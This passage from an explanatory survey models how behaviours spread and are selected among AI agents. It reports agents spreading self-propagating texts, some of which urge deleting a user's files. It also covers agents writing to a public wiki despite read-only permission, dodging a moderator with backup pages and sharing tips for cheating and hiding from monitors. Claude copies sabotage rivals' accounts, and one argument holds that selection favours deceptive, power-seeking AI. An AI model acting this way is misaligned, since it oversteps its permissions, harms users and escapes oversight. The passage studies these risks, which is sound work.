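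Anthropic tested nearly the opposite situation, in which one source is wrong and the rest are right. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

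As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models on the route task fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal listener that knows which scout to ignore. This suggests that uptake, the 25% in the earlier example, varies widely between models and may be falling.

A determined deceiver would be harder to catch than the scouts were. It could tell the truth until an important decision came up, or lie only about things that no other scout could see. An honest agent that has made a mistake may be even harder to catch, because everything else it reports could be true.

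Suspicion has the same drawback as resistance to conformity. An agent that dismisses any claim made by only one other agent would do well against Anthropic's liar, but it would also reject the one agent that had the true answer in Lutz's experiment.

### Ideas that carry instructions to spread them

Some messages include a request to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents that adopt them to spread them. To find effective ones, they had an LLM rewrite candidate texts over several generations and kept those that spread best.

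In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them had the text in its instructions and could only message the others. The researchers counted another agent as affected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its final memory file.

Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Spread also depended on the network, and few agents adopted the idea when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass it on.

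Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their coding work and wrote files to preserve the ideology through a restart. In one of 20 trials, they also probed the cloud system they were running on.

The second setting tested whether an idea could survive a long chain of brief encounters. Agents met in pairs, and the program erased their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea lasted only if an agent had saved it to a file. If an affected agent passes the idea on with probability *p* at each meeting, the idea tends to spread when that agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is equivalent to a reproduction number above one.

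Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried texts that told agents to do something specific, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Their results show why the storage location matters:

| Where the spreading agent kept the text | Success | Failure by the spreader | Failure by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers in the first agent's main instruction file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
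| Main instruction file of a later agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file of a later agent | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later agents kept the text in their main instruction file, so the average success rate after the first agent was roughly 50%. An affected agent would therefore have to meet more than two others for the text to spread. The low success rate in the last row comes mostly from agents that never brought the text up, often because they had missed or dismissed it when they started a new session. When agents did bring it up, the other agent adopted it more than half the time.

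The first row also shows that measuring only the first step can mislead. Researchers choose the first agent and put the text where it is most effective, so the success rate at that step can overstate the rate at later steps. Estimates of a reproduction number should cover at least two or three further steps.

How readily agents adopted the texts depended a lot on their circumstances. Agents with no task or defined personality were more susceptible. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because they got distracted. Agents trusted the messages less when the prompt said that the conversation was taking place on a social network. A short warning about ideas that promote their own spread made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers evolved new texts to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the text from its own instructions.

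A model that resisted one kind of text did not always resist another. GPT-5.4 had resisted the AI supremacy ideology in the coding project, but was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to texts containing a request for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to both kinds of text, and refused to spread the action texts even when the researchers planted them in its instructions.

The team also built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not evolve a text that spread through its posts. Only a hybrid that used an ordinary computer virus to overwrite an agent's instructions had moderate success. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread texts of this kind but no sign that any had been very successful. They conclude that the threat is real but currently limited, and fairly easy to defend against.

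The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests another possible reading, that realistic spread is hard to simulate. This objection is serious because many of the evolved texts are about consciousness, resonance and survival and include open requests to be copied, so a warning about self-spreading ideas describes them exactly. An agent may share a tip such as "this shortcut passes the test" simply to help, without any such request. Cheating spread between maths agents in a Google DeepMind experiment covered by Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. So there is good evidence that the spread of conspicuous texts is easy to prevent, but only weak evidence that this is true of useful tips.

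It is also weak for influences that agents can't recognise. In subliminal prompting, text with no apparent connection to a concept makes a model favour that concept. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) prompted one agent this way, and the bias spread through a whole network of six agents. It weakened along the way but stayed above its normal level in both network layouts they tried. As the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, an influence like this would be much harder to filter or monitor.

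However, this bias seems to weaken with each step from its source, unlike a typical epidemic disease. Someone who catches measles from a mild case can still become very ill. If the bias lost 30% of its strength at each step (an invented figure), about 17% would remain after five steps and less than 3% after ten. The experiment shows a risk to small teams, but six agents are too few to show whether the bias would persist in a population of thousands.

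### How a trace becomes a fixed route

The second route, through shared traces, is called stigmergy. In an experiment reported in 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with two equal branches. The ants laid scent as they walked and tended to follow the scent of earlier ants. At first they used both branches, but soon most used the same one. The branch they settled on varied between trials.

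The researchers described the next ant's choice with a formula:

*P(A) = (20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)*

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of ants that have already taken branches A and B. The first ant has a 50% chance of taking either. After 10 ants have taken A and 5 have taken B, the next ant's chance of taking A is 30² / (30² + 25²), or 59%. After 100 have taken A and 20 have taken B, it is 120² / (120² + 40²), or 90%.

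The number 20 makes the ants slow to respond to a faint trail, and the squares make them respond strongly to a clear one. With 10 passages against 5, branch A has had 67% of the traffic, but the next ant has only a 59% chance of choosing it, so its lead tends to shrink in percentage terms. With 100 against 20, it has had 83% of the traffic and the next ant has a 90% chance of choosing it, so its lead tends to grow. The lead starts tending to grow when *A* × *B* passes 400, for example at 25 passages against 17, and a branch that got ahead by chance can then become the fixed route.

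Without the squares, the chance of choosing A at 100 against 20 would be only 75%, which is lower than A's share of the traffic so far, so its lead would no longer reinforce itself. Applying the model to AI agents therefore requires measuring how strongly the agents respond to traces. A researcher could offer agents two equally good sets of instructions for a task, label each with an invented number of previous users, and record which one they choose. If the labels say 100 and 20, and more than 83% of agents (100 out of 120) choose the more popular set, its share of users will tend to grow.

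A written trace can also carry much more information than an ant's scent trail. One post that reads "this answer was accepted" may attract more agents than a hundred visits that leave no message. Agents can sometimes check such a post, which may stop a false trail from forming.

### The German wiki

In 2026, AI agents turned a little-used German programming wiki, DseWiki, into a shared notice board. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were among the researchers who uncovered this. They told Reuters they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. *Ant Colonies in the Machine* (Houston, 2026) reports that people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade.

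The agents appear to have been working on a test of web research, with permission to read websites but not to write to them. They found a way to write to old wikis anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents post test links on another wiki |
| May 24 | They begin posting links on DseWiki |
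| June 2 | A human moderator removes the posts |
| June 16 | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and make backups with names that start with "ZZZ" |
| June 22 | Activity stops, presumably because OpenAI intervened |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The messages suggest that the agents had limited time for their tasks and left answers to help one another finish. TechSpot reports that some agents received questions that others had already answered and could reply almost at once without doing the research. The posts also contained tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026).

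This was partly stigmergy in the biologists' sense, because an agent could benefit from a post without any contact with its author. But agents also asked one another for answers, as people do on a message board.

In one case, an agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported using it successfully. A single case can't establish a typical delay. But if each step took 14 minutes and the reproduction number were 1.5, the number of agents newly using the method at each step would grow tenfold in about 80 minutes. A human moderator who checked the site once a day would be far too slow to contain the spread.

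The jump on June 16 looks like positive feedback, in which each new answer made the wiki more useful and attracted more agents. It could also have other causes, such as OpenAI starting many more agents that day or giving them questions that were harder to answer from other sources. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know how many agents were running and what share of them visited the wiki. Neither figure can be worked out from the number of edits alone. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names, but this isn't a reliable count of agents, because they chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

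Nobody outside OpenAI knows how agents first found this wiki. Willison suggests that, if the agents were in training at the time, that training may have taught the model where to look. In that case a new agent might go to the wiki even if every trace were gone, which the two-branch model can't explain. OpenAI could check by giving copies of the model from before and after June the same task and an empty copy of the wiki. If only the later copies went to it, training would be the likely reason.

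Ants can't control how fast their scent evaporates, so modellers can usually treat that rate as fixed. On the wiki, the moderator's deletions removed old posts much as evaporation removes scent, but agents worked out the pattern of deletions and used the backups to get around it. A prediction that assumed old posts disappear at a steady rate would have failed within days.

The researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents based on the names the agents used and the internet addresses the posts came from. TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed this, but according to Import AI, OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers' reports of agents gathering on other sites. If those reports are right, the figures for one wiki understate how far the tactics spread.

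### Where epidemic models fail

A basic epidemic model assumes that every contact has the same chance of passing something on. AI agents evaluate what they receive, so the chance depends on the message, the model and the situation. Suppose half the agents in the first example run a model that always rejects the claim. If all the agents mix evenly, the reproduction number falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the spread dies out. But if the susceptible agents mostly contact one another, the reproduction number among them stays close to 1.5 and the claim can keep spreading, which an average for the whole population would not show.

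Agents may also seek out a tactic, whereas people rarely seek out an infection. An agent that is stuck is more likely to look for shortcuts and more willing to use one. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board in the attack on Hugging Face unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents used that board, according to Redwood Research. If 80% of the readers of an unauthorised board adopt a tactic, it doesn't follow that 80% of all agents would adopt it if someone sent it to them.

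Agents also rewrite messages. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a text promoting American dominance gradually turned into a remark about the Linux computers that the agents ran on. Some texts spread just as well after losing their original ideology. A message and its harmful content therefore need separate reproduction numbers. If a message has a reproduction number of 1.5 and 80% of retellings preserve the harmful part, the harmful version has a reproduction number of 1.2 and keeps spreading. If only 60% preserve it, that number falls to 0.9, and the harmful version dies out while harmless versions continue to spread.

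The most successful texts included instructions to copy them word for word, which partly protected them from being lost in retelling. But exact copies are easier to detect with a simple search, so harmful content may either risk being lost or remain easy to find. A tactic can avoid both problems if agents can reconstruct it from a loose description, as a competent programmer often can.

Spread is harder to model when notes are dangerous only in combination. Suppose one note gives the location of a restricted file and another gives its password, and an agent needs both to open the file. If each note independently reaches 58% of agents, about 34% will have both. Modellers can track two notes at once, but with 100 notes there are 4,950 possible pairs, and it may not be obvious in advance which pairs are dangerous.

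Finally, many agents can change their behaviour at once without passing anything to one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes spread between agents from spread from a shared environment, such as a code repository containing something that makes agents that read it misbehave. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a town falls ill after drinking from one contaminated well. The reproduction number between people may then be close to zero, and keeping them apart would not help. If AI agents that never read one another's messages change their behaviour soon after opening the same file, the file is the more likely source.

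## Predicting which behaviours selection favours

Errors and tactics can spread from one agent to another through messages and traces. A behaviour can also become common among agents that never have contact, because someone keeps or copies the agents that show it. This process is selection, and biologists' models of it can help predict which behaviours it favours among AI agents.

### What gets copied, by whom and on what measure

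Selection works only if variants differ, the successful ones get copied and the copies stay similar to their originals. AI agents can meet these conditions at several levels, and an analyst has to choose a level before predicting anything. In a customer-service business, the levels might look like this:

| What gets copied | Who copies it | Measure of success | What might spread by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
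| A prompt | An engineer | Number of cases closed | Closing cases without solving them |
| A model | Companies choosing a supplier | Test scores and price | Skill at well-known tests |
| A whole system of agents | A product team | Profit | Approving the system's own work |
| A development practice | Rival developers | Speed of release | Shorter safety testing |

Selection at these levels can favour different behaviours. A prompt that closes cases without solving them may spread within a company, while the company loses customers to rivals whose agents solve them.

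Researchers have applied selection to both models and prompts. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* describes a method that merges parent models' weights (the numbers that determine what a model does), makes small random changes, and favours the models that perform best. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* studies the copying of prompts that describe strategies for a repeated game. Cooperation survived 100 generations of copying among 50 GPT-4o agents, but its stability depended heavily on which agents played each other.

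Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how much the measure of success matters. They gave 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, instead of a fine, they paid 1 unit for each token (a short word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

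At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets, a little over 200 units a round, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the accuracy market and fell from 37% to 10% in the token market. The surviving prompts in the token market included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The model does this arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also made wrong answers more common. Biologists call features that change together in this way correlated traits.

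No agent knew the payment rules, got feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned to cut corners for money. An auditor who searched the agents' reasoning for such a plan would not have found one.

The researchers also ran a control in which the program removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%, although the change was not statistically significant. The model that reworded the prompts may tend to make them more thorough, which could explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market without selection. The collapse in the token market happened despite any such tendency. Few studies have a control like this. In an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, cooperation grew over generations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the rewriting of strategies could have caused the increase.

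### A contest over a prize

In those markets, an agent's income did not depend on what the other agents did. When agents compete directly, it usually does, and the replicator dynamics describe how the mix of strategies then changes. For two strategies, the equation is

*dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂)*

where *x* is the share of agents using strategy 1, *dx/dt* is how fast that share changes, and *f₁* and *f₂* are the average payoffs of the two strategies. Strategy 1 becomes more common whenever it earns more than strategy 2.

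The standard example is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of work that John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. Two agents want a prize worth 4, and each either fights or yields. If only one fights, it takes the prize. If both yield, they get 2 each on average. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, for an average loss of 3.

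| | Opponent fights | Opponent yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fights | −3 | 4 |
| Agent yields | 0 | 2 |

When 10% of the population fights, a fighter earns 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.3 on average, while an agent that yields earns 1.8, so fighting spreads. When 60% fight, a fighter loses 0.2 and an agent that yields earns 0.8, so fighting declines. The two strategies earn the same when 40% fight, and the population settles there.

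At that point every agent earns 1.2 on average. If nobody fought, they would all earn 2, but a single fighter among agents that yield would earn 4, so selection would favour fighting. An operator who removes every aggressive agent will therefore see aggression return as soon as a new aggressive variant appears. Raising the cost of fighting has a more lasting effect, because the stable share of fighters is the prize divided by the cost. A cost of 40 would reduce that share to 10%.

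### Anthropic's turf war

An experiment by Anthropic set up a contest much like this one. Three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to convert a program on a shared computer from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. Over four hours, they came to assume that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own programs.

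The researchers ran 120 of these contests for each model. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

The hawk–dove game includes a prize that only one agent can win, the losses from fighting and the option of yielding. It leaves out the truce, in which the agents explained their conflicting orders to each other, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In the game, an agent also sticks to one strategy for the whole contest, whereas some Mythos agents locked out their rivals and later let them back in. Two fighters in the game have equal chances of winning, but an agent with full control of the computer can win with almost no losses by locking the others out first.

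In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran the program best, and the losers accepted the result. Some animals also settle disputes by a convention instead of fighting. But the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral and still favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

The experiment measured how models behave in a conflict but involved no selection among them. Suppose a company copied its most successful agents and counted only completed conversions as success. A lockout would produce one success, while a truce would produce none until a human stepped in. The company would gradually replace agents that agree to truces with agents that lock out their rivals, unless it also counted the damage.

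### When the starting mix decides the outcome

Hawk–dove has one resting point, but other games have several. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. In a single game, defecting always scores higher. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can score higher, because each can punish the other's defections.

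Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play this game for them. Each program could read its opponent's code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. They measured each type's average score against each of the others and put these averages into the replicator equation.

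In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on the initial mix. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins that belong to the other player. There, the agents that simply maximised their score took over from any starting mix. The same model with the same three instructions led to different populations in different games, so a developer can't conclude from one game that cooperative agents will survive in another.

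The names of the types also describe only the instructions given to the agents. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents in direct play, and a population of them may contain less deception than the name suggests. An analyst would have to read the agents' programs to find out how deceptive they are.

### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. Most groups of AI agents are smaller. Biologists often describe small populations with the Moran process, in which at each step one agent gets copied, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. If a single new variant has *r* times the payoff of the others in a population of *N*, the chance that it eventually takes over is

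*(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)*

| Population | 10% worse than the rest | No advantage | 10% better than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 100 agents | 0.0003% | 1% | 9% |

A variant with a 10% advantage fails to take over a population of 100 about nine times out of ten, usually because it disappears while only a few agents have it. But if someone introduces it 20 times, it has an 85% chance of taking over at least once. In a population of ten, a variant that does 10% worse than the rest still has a 6% chance of taking over, so a company that has tried only a few agents can end up with a bad variant by luck.

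Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the Moran process to test whether aggressive strategies written by LLMs would take over a population. Four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three styles of prompt. Each population had 12 agents, and each combination of model and prompt style had 500 runs per condition. If the strategies were equally good, the share of runs in which aggression took over would match its starting share of the population.

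| Aggressive agents at the start | Share of runs aggression would win by luck | Runs it won, across the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2% to 27% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| 4 of 12, with random errors | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12, with random errors | 67% | 52% to 77% |

Without errors, aggression always did worse than it would have by luck alone, and when all three types started equal, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. The errors, which had a 10% chance of reversing each move, probably helped aggression because many cooperative strategies punish defection, so one accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations.

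Improving the strategies did not always make them safer. After Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91% as much as the cooperative ones, compared with 61% before. The aggressive strategies also won 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%.

Each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so an aggressive strategy could have lost because it was badly coded. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of four Chinese models. With the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies won between 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Cooperation was the most common winner in 6 of 12 combinations, and in 9 when a different model did the translation. The evidence that aggressive strategies rarely win is therefore stronger than the evidence that cooperative strategies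 win more often than neutral ones.

In both studies, the models wrote strategies on request and a program selected among them. The results compare the strategies a model writes when told to be aggressive or cooperative. They don't show that an ordinary agent would become more cooperative over time.

### What happens when the stakes rise

Agents can also change strategy by imitating one another. In a common model of imitation, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copies it with probability

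*1 / (1 + e^(−βd))*

where *d* is how much more the other agent earns and *β* is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. With a *β* of 0.1, an agent copies another that earns 1 point more about 52% of the time, barely more often than by chance. If someone multiplies all the payoffs by 100, the difference becomes 100 points and the agent copies almost every time. In the replicator equation, the same change only speeds up the process. An analyst who uses the imitation model therefore has to know the size of the payoffs as well as which strategy earns more.

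In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with the behaviour of real LLMs. They ran 10,000 ten-round repeated prisoner's dilemmas with five LLMs and prompts in five languages, and multiplied the payoffs by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. In their model of 100 imitating agents, four strategies coexisted when payoffs were tiny, but one of them, always defecting, took over almost completely when payoffs were large.

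The LLMs on average moved the opposite way, with less of their play resembling a strategy of always defecting as payoffs grew. At factors of 0.25 and above, 26% to 31% of their play resembled that strategy, compared with 45% to 100% in the imitation model. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 caused most of this difference. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the factor, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%.

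This doesn't refute the evolutionary model, which predicts which strategies remain after many rounds of copying. Nobody copied the successful LLMs in the experiment, which measured how fixed LLMs react to different numbers in a prompt. But researchers can't assume that an LLM behaves the same way with large payoffs as with small ones, so before using its behaviour in an evolutionary calculation, they would have to measure it at the stakes they care about.

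Instructions were also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told they were cooperative, whatever the size of the payoffs. Researchers who label agents by their instructions could therefore conclude that selfishness had spread when cooperative behaviour had spread instead.

### Agents that cooperate without adapting

An agent that cooperates reliably may not be responding to its situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. Players keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, they lose it all with a known probability.

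When that probability is 10%, players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average, while players who contribute an equal share of the target keep 20. Below a risk of 50%, the group does best if nobody contributes. But four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Several models could identify which choice earned more at a given risk, but when they played, they still contributed about the same amount.

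Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk to 0.3 units, but at a 10% risk it still contributed 19.8 units.

Selection matters more when agents have such fixed habits, because the group's behaviour then changes mainly when someone replaces one model with another. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents imitated the models that earned more. In a population of six that all played in the same game, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

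Qwen3 typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If its five partners each contribute 20 units and it contributes 18, the pool holds 118 and the group misses the target by 2. With a 90% risk of losing whatever they have left, the partners each keep 2 units on average and Qwen3 keeps 2.2. Qwen3 does better than its partners, but everyone would have kept 20 if it had contributed 2 units in the last round.

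In a population of 30 divided at random into games of six, agents also compete with members of other groups, and a group that reaches the target earns far more than one that fails. When the risk was moderate or high, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share. The winner changed at a population size of only seven or eight agents. At low risk, Qwen3 won in both populations. These results also depended on which models were available and on payoffs strongly influencing imitation, so they are better evidence that population size matters than that any one model will win.

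### Selection within groups and between them

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects in this example. For groups that start at the same size, it can be written as

*Δz = [Cov(wₖ, zₖ) + E(wₖΔzₖ)] / w*

Here *z* is the share of cooperative agents in the whole population and *Δz* is its change. In group *k*, *zₖ* is the share of cooperative agents, *Δzₖ* is the change in that share, and *wₖ* is how much the group grows, while *w* is the average growth of the groups. The covariance, *Cov*, measures selection between groups and is positive if groups with more cooperative agents grow more. The average, *E*, measures the change within groups.

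Suppose two groups have 100 agents each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. After a round of copying, the more cooperative group has grown to 150 agents, of which 76% cooperate, and the other has shrunk to 50, of which 16% cooperate. The share of cooperators has fallen by four percentage points in each group, but across the whole population it has risen from 50% to 61%, or 122 of the 200 agents. This rise of 11 points is the net result of a 15-point gain from selection between groups and a four-point loss from selection within them.

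If the smaller group later dies out, the larger one has no competitor and cooperation keeps falling, because selection between groups can sustain cooperation only while the groups differ. When all six agents play in one game, they form one group, so the between-group term is zero and the agent that contributes least has the advantage.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that group size also affects which behaviours selection favours. The study used strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared costs or resources. Selfish strategies took over in all three games when groups had 64 members, but selection between groups partly preserved cooperation in two of them when groups had four. Random differences in group composition may explain part of this result. If half the population cooperates and groups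 form at random, the share of cooperators typically varies by 25 percentage points between groups of four but by only about six between groups of 64, so selection between groups has much less variation to act on when groups are large.

This fits the finding that a larger population can favour the model that contributes its share. Huynh and colleagues kept each group at six and added more groups, whereas this study made the groups larger. They also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

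The same equation helps predict what happens when developers train agents by rewarding a whole team. If every member gets the team's score, no member gains by doing better than its teammates, and the within-group term is close to zero. It is exactly zero if all members run the same model, because the team has no variation to select. Only the team's score matters, much as only the colony's success matters for the evolution of ant workers.

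This removes the reason to undermine a teammate, but it can also reward agents for protecting one. Suppose agents in half the teams report a teammate that cheats on a test, and agents in the other half stay silent. The teams that report cheating score 60 because it gets corrected, and the silent teams score 80. If developers copy teams in proportion to their scores, the share that reports cheating falls from 50% to 43% after one round and 19% after five. Training usually adjusts one model gradually instead of copying and deleting teams, but it also strengthens whatever the higher-scoring teams did.

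Rewarding each agent separately would bring back competition within the team. The choice between team and individual rewards therefore determines whom the agents have reason to work against. Neither kind of reward protects people outside the team unless the score includes harm to them.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI as a whole. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary. AI systems vary, and companies and militaries compete by using them. An organisation that hands more work to AI, or uses an AI that deceives on its behalf, may beat one that doesn't. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, such as a tendency to deceive people and gain power. He adds that species that are selfish towards other species usually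 have an advantage over those that are altruistic.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans, with or without malicious intent. An AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed counts as selfish, and so does one that helps to develop more intelligent AIs that people understand less well. This broad definition makes the argument easier to defend but less striking, because a mechanical loom that replaced weavers would also count as selfish. The claim that AIs will deceive people and seize power needs separate evidence.

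In *The selfish machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI systems evolve more like farm animals than wild ones, because people direct the process with foresight. In nature, mutations arise blindly and whatever reproduces survives, whereas developers create variants on purpose and can choose the obedient and harmless ones, as people did when they bred wolves into dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

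This reply is persuasive about traits that people can see and care about, but human choice protects people only to the extent that they check what they are choosing. Breeders who chose dogs for their looks produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, in the token market, a simple rule about cost produced agents that were nearly always wrong. A buyer who checked the answers would have rejected those agents.

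Designed variation has the same limit. In that experiment, an LLM wrote each new prompt, so the changes weren't blind copying errors, and the LLM may even have tended to improve accuracy. Selection overcame any such tendency within 25 rounds. A developer who designs every variant carefully can still end up with a harmful one if the harm is correlated with what customers reward.

The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI able to evolve could bring about a major transition in evolution, and Boudry replied that AI is still "domesticated, not feral". An analyst can partly settle the question for a particular system by finding out who or what decides which agents get copied, and on what information. If a person reviews each new version for safety, the comparison with domestication fits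 well. If a program automatically copies the most profitable agents, Hendrycks's argument applies much better. He proposes to counter these pressures through the motivations developers give agents, constraints on what agents can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Selection among developers

Selection also acts on developers' own practices. In 2020, The Anh Han and three colleagues published a model of teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team either takes safety precautions or skips them to go faster, which risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams imitate those that earn more.

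In a simple version, the final prize is worth 100, far more than everything teams earn along the way. Skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, which raises its yearly earnings by the same factor, but brings a 50% risk of disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Team skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

On average, two careful teams earn 50 each and two reckless teams earn 37.5 each. But a team earns more by being reckless, whatever its rival does, so recklessness spreads and both teams end up worse off.

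At this speed, once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, teams would all do better if every team were careful. But starting from an even mix of careful and careless teams, selection favours carefulness only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between those levels, a rule requiring every team to take precautions would benefit the teams themselves. Below 33%, the same rule would cost them money.

These figures count only the teams' payoffs. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want precautions even when the risk of one was much lower, but the teams would have no additional reason to take them unless they had to pay for the harm. The model fits best when many teams copy whatever earns the most. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so luck may strongly affect which practices survive, and one company's decision to be careful or reckless could change the course of the race.

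## Predicting overload when agents share limited resources

Agents can also harm one another by sharing a resource that can serve only some of them at once, such as a charging station, a wireless channel or a computer that runs jobs for other programs. This can happen even if they never copy, persuade or fight anyone. Whether the resource overloads depends on how much the agents ask for on average and how often they ask at the same time.

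### One average, three levels of risk

Suppose 100 agents each request a resource with probability one half, and the system can serve 55. Average demand is 50, but if the agents choose independently, demand exceeds capacity about 14% of the time.

If the agents are divided into ten blocks of ten, and all agents in a block make the same choice, the system overloads when six or more blocks ask at once. This happens in 386 of the 1,024 possible combinations, or 38%. If all 100 agents make the same choice, the system overloads half the time.

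| How the agents choose | Overload with capacity 55 | Overload with capacity 45 | Capacity that keeps overload to about 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14% | 82% | 61 |
| In ten identical blocks | 38% | 62% | 80 |
| All together | 50% | 50% | 100 |

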